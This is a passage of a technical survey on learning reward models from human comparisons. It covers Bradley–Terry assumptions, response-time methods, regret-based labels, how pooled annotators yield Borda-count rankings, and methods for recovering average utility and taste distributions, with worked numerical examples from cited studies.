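The scale of the reward model's scores depends on the noise level it assumes. If the annotator's noise level is s, a model that assumes s = 1 learns the true utilities divided by s. Knox and colleagues leave the noise level out of most of their analysis because changing it has the same effect as rescaling the reward. Halving every score has the same effect on the final language model as doubling the penalty weight β, so the developer can partly compensate later by tuning β, which corrects for a uniform error in the noise level.

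Tuning β does not help if the noise varies between prompts. Suppose an annotator has noise scale s = 1 on cooking questions and s = 2 on legal questions, and the better answer leads by 2 units of utility in both. The annotator picks the better answer 88% of the time for cooking and 73% for law, so the fitted leads are 2 and 1. If annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model fits both subjects exactly. We therefore cannot tell from the labels whether the annotator cares less about legal answers or judges them less reliably.

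### Three simulated annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues tried using response times to help recover the distances between utilities, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. Their method, ResponseRank, assumes only that faster answers indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. They compared it with a standard Bradley–Terry model and with a regression that assumes an exact formula linking response time to the difference in utility.

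The researchers simulated three kinds of annotator. One always picked the item with the higher utility, and another followed the Bradley–Terry model. The last followed a drift-diffusion model, a psychological account of decisions in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option. The two noisy annotators made mistakes in about 8% of comparisons. A network with random weights computed each item's true utility from its 20 random attributes. Each model learned from only 50 comparisons, and the researchers repeated each condition 100 times.

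The table gives the average correlation between true and fitted distances. In the columns marked "varying speeds", the researchers divided the comparisons into five groups and multiplied each group's response times by a different random factor, as if some annotators were slower than others.

| Simulated annotator | Choices only | Exact formula, equal speeds | Exact formula, varying speeds | ResponseRank, varying speeds |
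|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

The exact formula had generated the response times for the noiseless and Bradley–Terry annotators. It gave the best results when speeds were equal and by far the worst when they varied. The formula was wrong for the drift-diffusion annotator, and the response times added no information beyond the choices. ResponseRank was only slightly less accurate when the formula was right, and it kept its advantage when speeds varied.

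The model trained only on choices did about equally well with all three annotators, but this is weak evidence that it works when the choice rule is wrong, because the mismatch in this experiment is in the response times. In a drift-diffusion model with symmetric thresholds and no starting bias, as in this simulation, the probability of choosing an option is a logistic function of the difference in utility. The drift-diffusion annotator's choices therefore follow the Bradley–Terry model with a different noise level, and the noiseless annotator is the limit as the noise goes to zero. All three have the same utilities up to scale, and the correlation ignores scale.

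A researcher could have spotted that mismatch in the data by comparing average response times between groups, because some groups were several times slower than others. The correlation for the choices-only model rose from about 0.34 with 25 comparisons to about 0.52 with 50, but the experiment stopped at 50, so it cannot show what happens as the data grow further.

### Regret or summed reward

When annotators compare stretches of behaviour, researchers usually assume that they add up the rewards in each stretch and apply the Bradley–Terry model to the totals. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour. If no chance is involved, it equals

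regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that the best behaviour would earn from a given position onwards.

Suppose every step earns a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away, so V(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal earn −2 and leave three to go, so their regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away from it also earn −2 but leave seven to go, so their regret is 4. An annotator who sums rewards is indifferent between the two, but one who judges by regret picks the steps towards the goal with probability σ(4), or 98%.

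In their simulations, Knox and colleagues generated 100 small grid worlds in which a delivery van gains or loses rewards on its way to a destination. For each world, they created labels under each rule, with and without noise, then fitted a reward function assuming the same rule. At every dataset size, learning from regret led to near-optimal behaviour in more of the worlds.

Each model learned from an annotator who matched its assumptions, so the simulations compare how informative the two kinds of label are, not how the models perform when their assumptions are wrong. Summed-reward labels have a particular weakness in tasks that can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every step leaves the choice probabilities unchanged when the stretches being compared are equally long, but it turns a reward of −1 per step into +1, so the best plan is never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues report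 that the summed-reward model performs catastrophically badly in such grid worlds unless they add a workaround.

The mismatched case can be worked out from their definition. The regret of a stretch is the sum of the shortfalls at each step, so an annotator who minimises regret chooses exactly like one who sums rewards, with the negative of each shortfall as the reward. In the example, a step towards the goal has a shortfall of 0 and a step away has a shortfall of 2. A network that can score every step freely will learn scores of 0 and −2, up to a constant, and predict the annotator's choices perfectly, so the wrong assumption cannot be detected from the labels. The error matters if the goal moves, because the learned scores still favour steps towards the old goal, whereas the true reward of −1 per step would lead the system to the new one.

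Knox and colleagues note that the two rules coincide when both stretches start from the same position and run to the end of the task with no chance involved. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if each answer counts as the whole task, but two excerpts from a longer piece of work do not.

### Checking the choice rule

A researcher can in principle detect annotators who violate the Bradley–Terry model, because their odds around some cycle of comparisons will not multiply to 1. For the annotator with the 0.7 cycle, about 25 repeats of each pair would put each winning rate two standard errors above one half. Preference datasets for language models seldom repeat a pair, so a researcher would have to compare the reward model with a more flexible one that predicts the winner from both responses together, without scoring either. If the flexible model has a lower loss on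 held-out labels, the Bradley–Terry model fails to capture some pattern in the annotators' choices.

The difference in loss may be small. An error of 0.05 in a probability near one half adds only about 0.005 to the average loss. Even if the flexible model predicted the true probabilities exactly, it would take about 1,600 held-out labels for its advantage to reach two standard errors. Learning those probabilities would take far more labels than that.

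Pukdee and colleagues suggest a different check, based on their proof that the Bradley–Terry model holds whenever the winning and losing responses are independent of each other for a given prompt. Strong dependence, such as when someone writes the winning response by editing the losing one, would be a warning sign that the model may not hold. They mention standard tests of conditional independence, but expect these to be hard to apply to high-dimensional data such as text.

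This check can also raise false alarms. Suppose an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and compares two random responses. If the loser was excellent, the winner was probably excellent too, so winner and loser are dependent even though the model is correct. The theorem guarantees only that some other dataset with the same choice probabilities would have independent winners and losers.

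No check of this kind can detect a wrong noise level or a wrong f and g, because annotators who differ only in these respects all obey the Bradley–Terry model. To detect these errors, researchers need information about the annotators' preferences from another source. Knox and colleagues had this information because they taught participants the reward, which was the dollar value of each event in the delivery task. Participants then practised driving the van and compared pairs of short routes. After removing participants who had not understood the task, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

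Because the reward was known, the researchers could test the choice rules directly. They fitted only a scaling factor for each rule. The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. They also grouped pairs that had the same difference in summed reward. If people were adding up rewards, their choices within a group should have differed only by chance. In the two groups large enough to test, choices still depended on how much each route had improved or worsened the van's position, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. This is good evidence against the summed-reward rule for these participants, but weaker evidence for regret. A loss of 0.57 is not far below guessing, and the results don't show how much of that loss comes from noise in people's choices and how much a third rule could explain.

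## Pooled annotators and the single reward they produce

A pool of annotators can violate the Bradley–Terry model even if every member follows it exactly. When several people label one dataset anonymously, its choice probabilities are averages over the group, and usually no single set of scores reproduces them. Training still converges on the closest Bradley–Terry model, a compromise between the annotators that can favour an output none of them likes.

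### Iced, hot and lukewarm coffee

Dumoulin and colleagues split their two-peaked density between two simulated annotators. One likes iced coffee and has the narrow peak at −2.5, and the other likes hot coffee and has the broad peak at 2.5. For each comparison, the simulation picks the iced-coffee drinker with probability 0.4 or the hot-coffee drinker with probability 0.6, and offers that annotator two coffees at random temperatures. It records which coffee the annotator preferred but not which annotator it was.

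The peaks and weights are the same as in the earlier test, where one annotator liked both temperatures, but the choice probabilities are very different.

| Comparison | One annotator who likes both | Two annotators, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Iced (−2.5) beats hot (2.5) | 73% | 40% |
| Iced (−2.5) beats lukewarm (0) | 98% | 40% |
| Hot (2.5) beats lukewarm (0) | 96% | 57% |

An annotator who likes both hot and iced coffee rarely picks lukewarm. When labels from a hot drinker and an iced drinker are pooled, lukewarm beats iced 60% of the time, because the hot drinker nearly always prefers it, and beats hot 43% of the time, mostly because of the iced drinker. When Dumoulin and colleagues fitted a model to the pooled labels as if they came from one person, it missed both peaks and favored lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys.

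A smaller version with five temperatures (−6, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 6) shows why. Each annotator always picks the coffee closer to their favourite temperature. The table gives each temperature's Borda count, its average probability of being preferred to the other four. The last column gives the density implied by the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores when all ten pairs are equally common.

| Temperature | Iced drinker's rank | Hot drinker's rank | Borda count | Fitted density |
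|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing (−6) | 3 | 5 | 0.20 | 4% |
| Iced (−2.5) | 1 | 4 | 0.55 | 18% |
| Lukewarm (0) | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 39% |
| Hot (2.5) | 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 32% |
| Scalding (6) | 5 | 3 | 0.30 | 7% |

Lukewarm is both annotators' second choice, so it beats three of its four rivals whichever annotator chooses, and its Borda count is 0.75. Hot beats all four rivals when the hot drinker chooses but beats only scalding when the iced drinker chooses, so its Borda count is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70. The fitted model ranks lukewarm first and predicts that it beats hot 55% of the time, but in the data it does so only 40% of the time.

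Lukewarm ranks first because the options include freezing and scalding, which are nobody's favourite. Every annotator prefers lukewarm to freezing, but the iced drinker prefers freezing to hot. If the researcher leaves out freezing and scalding, the Borda counts become 0.6 for hot, 0.5 for lukewarm and 0.4 for iced, and the model ranks hot first.

The range of temperatures matters in the continuous example too. If temperatures are uniformly distributed between −10 and 10, the Borda count is about 0.69 at the iced peak and 0.75 at the hot peak. It is highest, at 0.78, near a temperature of 1.3, so with unlimited data the top-ranked coffee would be slightly warmer than lukewarm.

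Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in text. They simulated two annotators with language models, one trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. When the two annotators shared the labelling of 32,768 pairs, a model trained on their labels produced medium-length sentences much more often than either of them did. When a single simulated annotator favoured both short and long sentences, a model trained on its labels learned to produce both.

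### Why the scores follow the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons pooled from any group of annotators ranks outputs by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following.

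The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose all pairs are equally common and A has a higher fitted score than B. The model then gives A a better chance than B of beating any other output, and a more than even chance of beating B, so it predicts more total wins for A. A must therefore have won more often in the data too, which means it has the higher Borda count.

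The theorem assumes unlimited data, uniformly drawn pairs and a score function that can give each output any value. It still holds if training penalises large scores. The ranking can change if the pairs are not drawn uniformly.

Ranking by Borda count can differ from ranking by average utility, the mean value that people in the population place on an output. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If the information has a utility of 10 for the 20% of users who need it and −1 for the others, its average utility is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Including it is therefore better on average, but users prefer an answer that leaves it out in 80% of comparisons.

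The two rankings can differ even when the majority always sides with the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three outputs.

| Output | Value to each person | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.25 |

A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time, so the majority in each pair prefers the output with the higher average. The fitted model still ranks B above A because B's many wins over C outweigh its losses to A.

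### A test with a known average

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation whose outputs are numbers a between 0 and 1. When a is below 0.8, the output's utility u equals a for everyone. When a is 0.8 or above, u is either 2a or 0 with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable that takes the same value for both outputs in a comparison. The average utility is therefore a for every output, and a = 1 has the highest average utility.

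The Borda counts follow from the definition. An output below 0.8 beats all the lower outputs, which make up a share a of the interval. It also beats those above 0.8 half the time, when they are worth 0, which adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. An output above 0.8 beats everything below it when the hidden variable is favourable. When it is unfavourable, the output loses to everything below 0.8 and ties with the rest, which earns 0.1. The average of a and 0.1 is 0.05 + a/2, so

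Borda count = a + 0.1 for a < 0.8, and 0.05 + a/2 for a ≥ 0.8.

The count rises to 0.9 just below a = 0.8, drops to 0.45, then rises to 0.55 at a = 1. The output at a = 1 has the highest average utility but ranks level with the one at a = 0.45. A system that picked the highest score would choose an output just below a = 0.8 and lose a fifth of the achievable average utility.

In the simulation, a standard reward model's learned utilities closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average utility. The evidence is a plot, which is enough here because the two predictions differ so much. One curve rises steadily, while the other drops by half at 0.8.

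The researchers also pooled two labelling objectives in a language-model experiment using HH-RLHF, which contains comparisons that annotators judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. Reward models could often infer the objective from the prompt, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. They then fitted reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a chatbot's safety training. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one.

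| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model falls between the other two on both measures. This fits the theory, although many other ways of blending two objectives would also produce intermediate results. The experiment has no true utilities, so it cannot show that the blend followed the Borda count.

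### Why comparisons do not determine the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data for every pair. Their proof uses noiseless annotators and two outputs, A and B. A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the others, so its average is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the others, so its average is −1. Half the labels favour B in both populations, so any method that uses only the labels must rank A and B the same way in both, and will be wrong for one of them.

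The coffee example has the same ambiguity. Suppose each annotator values their first choice at 10 and their fourth at 1. If lukewarm coffee is worth 8 to each annotator, it has the highest average value, ahead of hot coffee at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. If lukewarm is worth only 3, hot has the highest average. Both cases produce the same rankings and therefore the same labels.

Noisy annotators reveal more about how strong preferences are, because people with strong preferences make fewer mistakes. If the people in the two-output example chose by the Bradley–Terry rule, B would win 61% of comparisons in the first population and 39% in the second. But noise does not remove all the ambiguity. An even split could come from a population in which everyone is indifferent, or from one in which 68% of people prefer B by 1 unit and 32% prefer A by 4.7 units, so that B's average utility is about 0.8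 below A's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even when people disagree, the fitted scores rank outputs by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across outputs and have the same distribution for every output, plus a mild technical condition. Roughly, the second requirement means that people must disagree about every output to the same degree. The coffee drinkers violate the independence requirement because anyone who likes iced coffee dislikes hot.

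Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much the ambiguity can reduce average utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the method's result. They assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model in which β controls how strongly utility affects choice. When β is large, the best possible method, Nash learning, has a distortion of about β/2. It trains a system to win comparisons against any alternative instead of maximising a score. The usual method, fitting a reward model and maximising it, has a distortion of at least about β. If the system must also stay close to a pretrained model, this distortion can grow exponentially with β or without limit, depending on how the researcher draws the pairs. These worst-case results do not show how much utility a typical population loses.

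### Counting majorities instead of fitting probabilities

Two later methods recover the average by adding something to the standard setup. The first, *The Sign Estimator*, posted in October 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds an assumption about the population. It keeps the usual score function and anonymous data but replaces cross-entropy, which depends on the predicted probability of each label, with a loss that counts only how many labels the scores get wrong. The model minimises this loss by scoring the majority's choice higher in each pair.

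This recovers the average if tastes are symmetric around it, meaning that for every person who departs from the average in one direction, another departs equally far in the opposite direction. Suppose the average person prefers A to B by m units, and consider two people whose leads for A are m + d and m − d. If both follow the Bradley–Terry rule, their probabilities of picking A sum to

σ(m + d) + σ(m − d) = 1 + σ(m + d) − σ(d − m).

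This is greater than 1 whenever m is positive, so each such pair of people picks A more than half the time on average, and so does the whole population. The majority choice is therefore always the option with the higher average utility.

Even when a population's preferences are symmetric around their average, the standard method can fail to recover that average. Suppose outputs have two features, and half the population weights them (2, −1) while the other half weights them (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0). If the differences in features are independent and normally distributed, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data gives a direction about 13° away from the average, tilted towards the second group. This happens because the first group has stronger preferences, and strengthening a preference hardly changes the probability of a choice that is already almost certain. The majority on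 each pair still prefers the output that scores higher under the average weights.

The guarantee applies to scores that are a weighted sum of known features. It also requires feature differences that vary continuously, including some close to zero, because nearly even comparisons locate the boundary between preferring A and preferring B. The method recovers the direction of the average weights but not their size. Its angular error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the standard rate. A count of errors gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the researchers replaced the count with a smooth curve and made it steeper during training.

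To test the method, the researchers needed a diverse population whose average was known. They used 200 simulated personas, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated each persona's probability of preferring one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a set of 2,880 feature weights to each persona's probabilities and treated the average of the 200 sets as the truth. They then simulated choices from the fitted weights and trained both methods on the pooled choices.

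With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was about 63° for the standard method and 41° for the sign estimator. The fitted scores disagreed with the true average on about 12% of pairs for the standard method and 8% for the sign estimator. With 12 times the variance in tastes, the angles rose to 74° and 50°, and the gap between the methods widened slightly. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the improvement does not depend on exact symmetry.

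An error of 41° is still large. If the pairs varied equally in every direction, a reward with that error would disagree with the average on 23% of them (41/180). The measured rate is 8%, which suggests that much of the error is in directions that seldom affect a comparison. The error could come from having too few labels for 2,880 weights, or from asymmetric tastes, which more data would not fix. The standard method's 63° also combines sampling error with the bias from pooling. Giving every persona the average weights and repeating the test would show how much error remains when the personas don't disagree.

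SILO's 2026 talk abstract *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity* calls the assumption needed to recover average utility "relatively mild". But symmetry fails whenever a minority cares much more than the majority. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of users vote against the information, so a method that follows majorities will leave it out, just as the standard one does. In the five-coffee example, majority votes reproduce the hot drinker's ranking, which puts hot first. Hot does have the highest average utility if lukewarm is worth 3 to both annotators, but not if it is worth 8.

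### Giving quick answers more weight

The second method also records how long each person takes to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model, as one of Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated annotators did. In this model, evidence accumulates with an average drift v, equal to the person's utility for A minus their utility for B. The person picks A if the evidence reaches the boundary b before −b, and B otherwise, so the probability of picking A is σ(2bv).

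Response times can distinguish the two populations in the impossibility proof. With b = 1, a person whose utilities differ by 3 takes 0.33 units of time on average, and one whose utilities differ by 1 takes 0.76. The faster responders are therefore the people who like B in the first population and the people who dislike it in the second.

Echenique and colleagues convert each response into a weighted vote. For any known boundary, they derive a weight w(t) for a response at time t such that the vote, +w(t) for A or −w(t) for B, equals the person's true drift v on average. They prove that no other smooth weight does this. With b = 1, a choice made after 0.25 units of time counts as 3 votes, one after 0.5 units as 1 vote, and one after a full unit as 0.16 votes. Because each vote equals the voter's drift on average, the mean over many people converges to the average utility difference, even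 if each person votes only once and anonymously.

The method must also estimate the boundary, mainly from the fastest responses. A higher boundary makes very quick decisions rarer, and their frequency depends much more on the boundary than on the drift. To handle many outputs, Echenique and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They regress the weighted votes on the feature differences by ordinary least squares and prove that the result converges to the population's average weights. The tastes can have any bounded distribution, symmetric or not, but everyone must share the same boundary, and a person's tastes must not affect which pairs they see.

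In simulations, the researchers set the boundary to 1.25 and averaged every result over 50 repetitions. With two options, the average utility difference was 0.25, and individual differences followed one of two distributions. With four features, the weights followed one of four distributions. In every case, the error of the response-time method kept falling, while the error of the standard Bradley–Terry method levelled off above zero, even though the researchers gave it the true boundary. The response-time method was only moderately less accurate when it had to estimate the boundary.

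In an invented population with the same average and boundary, half the people have a difference of 1.5 and the other half −1. The standard method estimates the average as 0.04 instead of 0.25, however many labels it gets. The permanent error in the four-feature simulations may matter less for ranking, because three of the four distributions were clearly symmetric, with independent weights of equal variance. In such populations, pooling mostly makes the estimated weights too small, by about a quarter in this design, and leaves their direction nearly right.

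The researchers also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount after a delay of up to a year. Because each person made many choices, the researchers could fit a Bradley–Terry model to each person separately and use the average of the 98 results as the target. They then drew up to 5,000 choices, removed the names and tried to recover the target's direction. The standard method levelled off at a cosine similarity of about 0.993 to 0.994, or an angle of about 6.5°. The response-time method reached 0.998, or 3.6°. The improvement is real but small, the problem has only two features, and the target is itself estimated with the Bradley–Terry model.

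The shared boundary is probably the weak point in practice. A cautious person with strong preferences takes longer to choose, and the method will wrongly treat the delay as indifference. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, differences in speed similarly made the exact formula less accurate than choices alone. Very fast responses are another risk, since with b = 1 an accidental click after 0.01 units of time would count as 99 votes.

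Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for different boundaries and for the time people need to take in the options before deciding. Reading time matters especially for language models, because an annotator may spend minutes reading two long answers and only seconds choosing between them. Developers would also have to start recording response times, which standard preference datasets lack.

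### Whether the average is the right target

Both methods aim at the average utility, and several researchers argue that a single reward model should do the same. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* concludes that a single policy for all users does best by following the average reward across user types. Gölz and colleagues call satisfying users on average "a minimal requirement" for a system that serves people with different preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If society's preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities.

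The theorem does not specify how to compare one person's utility with another's. Echenique and colleagues use the shared boundary to compare them, which gives more weight to people who decide faster. A critic could reasonably object that decision speed measures how easy a choice was, not how much it matters in the person's life.

Siththaranjan and colleagues see a case for the Borda count as well. It replaces each person's utility for an output with the share of outputs that the person ranks below it, so each person counts for at most one vote, however strong their feelings. This cap is why the model neglects the low-income students, but it also limits extremists' influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". If 1% of people value an output at 200 and the rest value it at −1, its average utility is about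 1, and a system that maximizes average utility would choose it over an output worth 0 to everyone. Under the Borda count, the same 1% can change an output's score by at most 0.01.

Ranking also removes the incentive to exaggerate, though annotators can still gain by lying about the order. The hot drinker in the five-temperature example could claim to prefer scalding coffee to lukewarm. Lukewarm's Borda count would then fall from 0.75 to 0.60, and hot would win with 0.70. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a separate vote on each choice the system will face avoids this problem, provided that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. Each person only votes for one side, so neither exaggerating nor voting falsely can help them. But these votes don't record intensity, so the result cannot reflect that the low-income students care more than everyone else.

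A developer could also decline to choose a single winner. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that following a randomly chosen participant's preferences also gives people no reason to lie. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, 2026) proposes systems that reflect the population's preferences in proportion, with limits on how much a group can gain by manipulation. Either approach would suggest serving the coffee drinkers iced coffee about 40% of the time and hot coffee the rest. The fitted reward model cannot supply those proportions. Sampling from its density would give lukewarm coffee 39% of the time, and its scores do not show that there were two kinds of drinker.

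## Whether comparisons reveal how tastes vary across people

A developer who wants to serve people with different tastes needs to know the taste distribution, which is how reward functions vary from person to person. If each person contributes one anonymous choice between two outputs, the labels may not determine this distribution, however many people take part. Slightly more informative labels can remove much of the ambiguity. Researchers have tried adding a third option, asking the same question twice, and letting people abstain.

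### Opposite tastes cancel

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove the negative result with a short counterexample. They assume that a person's score for an output is a weighted sum of known features, with weights β that differ from person to person. Suppose the only feature is how detailed an answer is. Half the population gives detail a weight of b, and the other half gives it −b. If answer A has d more units of detail than answer B, the share of people who pick A is

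½σ(bd) + ½σ(−bd) = ½,

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Every pair splits evenly, whatever b is.

Any population in which each taste is exactly as common as its opposite produces the same labels. The weights could follow a bell curve centred on zero or fall into six groups arranged symmetrically around zero. People could disagree mildly or strongly, or nobody could care about detail at all.

Opposite tastes also cancel in lopsided populations. Suppose 60% of people give detail a weight of 2 and 40% give it −2. The share who pick A is then

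0.6σ(2d) + 0.4σ(−2d) = 0.4 + 0.2σ(2d).

Now suppose that 20% of people have a weight of 2 and the other 80% don't care. The share is 0.2σ(2d) + 0.8 × ½, which is the same expression. A divided population and a mostly indifferent one therefore produce the same share on every pair.

Both populations have an average weight of 0.4. Under the linear model, unlimited comparisons can determine this average if they include pairs that differ very little in detail. For such pairs, the share who pick A exceeds one half by about a quarter of the average weight times the difference in detail. The variance of the weights is 3.84 in the divided population and 0.64 in the indifferent one, but no set of single comparisons can distinguish the two populations.

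However, the counterexample needs people whose tastes are opposite in every respect. Suppose everyone also gives accuracy a weight of 1, while half give detail a weight of 1 and half give it −1. Take a pair in which A is 2 units more accurate and 2 units more detailed. People who like detail pick A with probability σ(4), or 98%, and people who dislike it pick A with probability σ(0), or 50%, so A wins 74% of the time. If nobody cared about detail, A would win 88% of the time. Pairs with equal detail show how much people value accuracy, so the shortfall must come from disagreement about detail. In general, if nobody's weights are the exact opposite of anyone else's, people's choices don't cancel out, and single comparisons can in principle identify the whole distribution. This depends heavily on each person's choices following the Bradley–Terry model with linear scores.

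### Why a third option helps

Suppose instead that each person sees three answers, one brief, one medium and one detailed, and picks the best. The natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to its score. If the answers are one unit of detail apart, a person with weight b or −b picks the medium one with probability 1/(1 + e^b + e^−b). This probability falls as b grows, because people who strongly like or dislike detail are more likely to pick the detailed or the brief answer.

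| Weights in the two equal groups | Share picking the more detailed of two | Share picking the medium answer of three | Share giving the same answer if asked twice about a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody cares) | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 and −1 | 50% | 24% | 61% |
| 2 and −2 | 50% | 12% | 79% |
| 5 and −5 | 50% | 0.7% | 99% |

A short expansion shows where the extra information comes from. If one option has a small lead t over its rivals, its probability of being chosen is approximately

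½ + t/4 against one rival, and ⅓ + 2t/9 + t²/27 against two equal rivals.

A person's lead t is their weight multiplied by the difference in detail. Averaged over people, the t² term is proportional to the average squared weight, which measures how far tastes spread from zero. With one rival, the t² term and all higher even powers are missing.

In *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (2012), Fox, Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, choices among three or more options can identify the entire taste distribution, even if each person makes only one choice. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for preference learning.

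- The moments of the distribution (the averages of successive powers of the weights) must not grow too fast. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this condition. The log-normal distribution, whose tail is heavier, does not, so the theorem offers no guarantee for it.
- The options' features must vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- People's tastes must be independent of the options they see.

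Developers could easily violate the last condition. If people judge answers to their own questions, lawyers will mostly compare legal answers, so their tastes will be hard to separate from the effects of the subject. The second condition also holds only approximately for text, because a dataset contains a finite number of responses.

A developer can also accidentally discard the extra information. Suppose people rank all three answers by choosing the best and then the better of the remaining two. If the developer splits each ranking into three pairs and shuffles them with everyone else's, each pair has the ordinary Bradley–Terry probabilities for the person who ranked it, so the pairs again split evenly in the symmetric populations. To keep the information, the developer has to record which comparisons came from the same person.

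A distribution that is identifiable in principle can still be hard to estimate. With weights of 1 and −1 and answers one unit apart, about 110 three-way choices would put the medium answer's expected share two standard errors below one third. With weights of 0.1 and −0.1, it would take about 720,000. Detecting this milder disagreement would take fewer choices if the answers differed much more in their level of detail.

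### Recovering the shape of the distribution

Economists call a choice model whose weights vary across people a mixed logit, and they have used it since 1980 to study demand for cars. As in tests of reward models, they check whether a fitted model recovers a known target, in this case a distribution of tastes. Fosgerau and Hess (2009), in *A comparison of methods for representing random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, simulated data from known distributions and compared six ways of fitting them. Four methods each used a common continuous distribution. The other two were more flexible: one adjusted a base distribution with a series of polynomials, and the other mixed several continuous distributions. The two flexible methods achieved similar likelihoods but had different strengths and weaknesses.

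Two fits with similar likelihoods predict the observed choices about equally well, but they can imply quite different distributions of tastes. Suppose everyone cares about detail, with half the population giving it a weight of 0.86 and the other half a weight of −0.86, but the researcher assumes that the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If people choose among three answers spaced one unit apart in detail, 26% pick the medium one. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 predicts the same 26%, so the fit looks perfect even though it wrongly implies that many people hardly care about detail.

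The error appears when the answers are further apart. At three units, the normal distribution predicts that 14% of people will pick the medium answer, but only 7% do. A researcher whose options were all similar would never see this discrepancy, however large the sample. The theorem therefore requires features that vary. For the same reason, a test of whether a model recovers tastes should check the fitted distribution as well as the predicted choices.

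### A test with three personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues simulated a population that includes two groups with exactly opposite tastes, to test whether three-way choices help in practice. They used 990 short phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. Each simulated personality has five weights, one for each trait. The weights are (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5) for 30% of the population, the same with the signs reversed for another 30%, and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0) for the remaining 40%. Each simulated person chose once, from either two or three phrases.

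The researchers then trained a set of language models with EM-DPO, which combines DPO with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for finding hidden groups. The algorithm starts with several copies of a model. It uses how well each copy predicts a person's choices to estimate how likely that person is to belong to each group, then retrains every copy with those probabilities as weights. They repeated this cycle five times with Mistral 7B, a small open language model, and scored each personality using whichever model suited it best.

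| Training | Accuracy, first personality | Accuracy, its opposite | Accuracy, third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One ordinary DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The two-way results fit the theory well. When two opposite personalities have equal shares, their preferences cancel out in the labels, so the labels are equally consistent with a population in which 60% of people have no tastes. A model trained on these labels should predict the choices of either opposite personality only slightly better than chance, if at all, but it should still learn something about the third.

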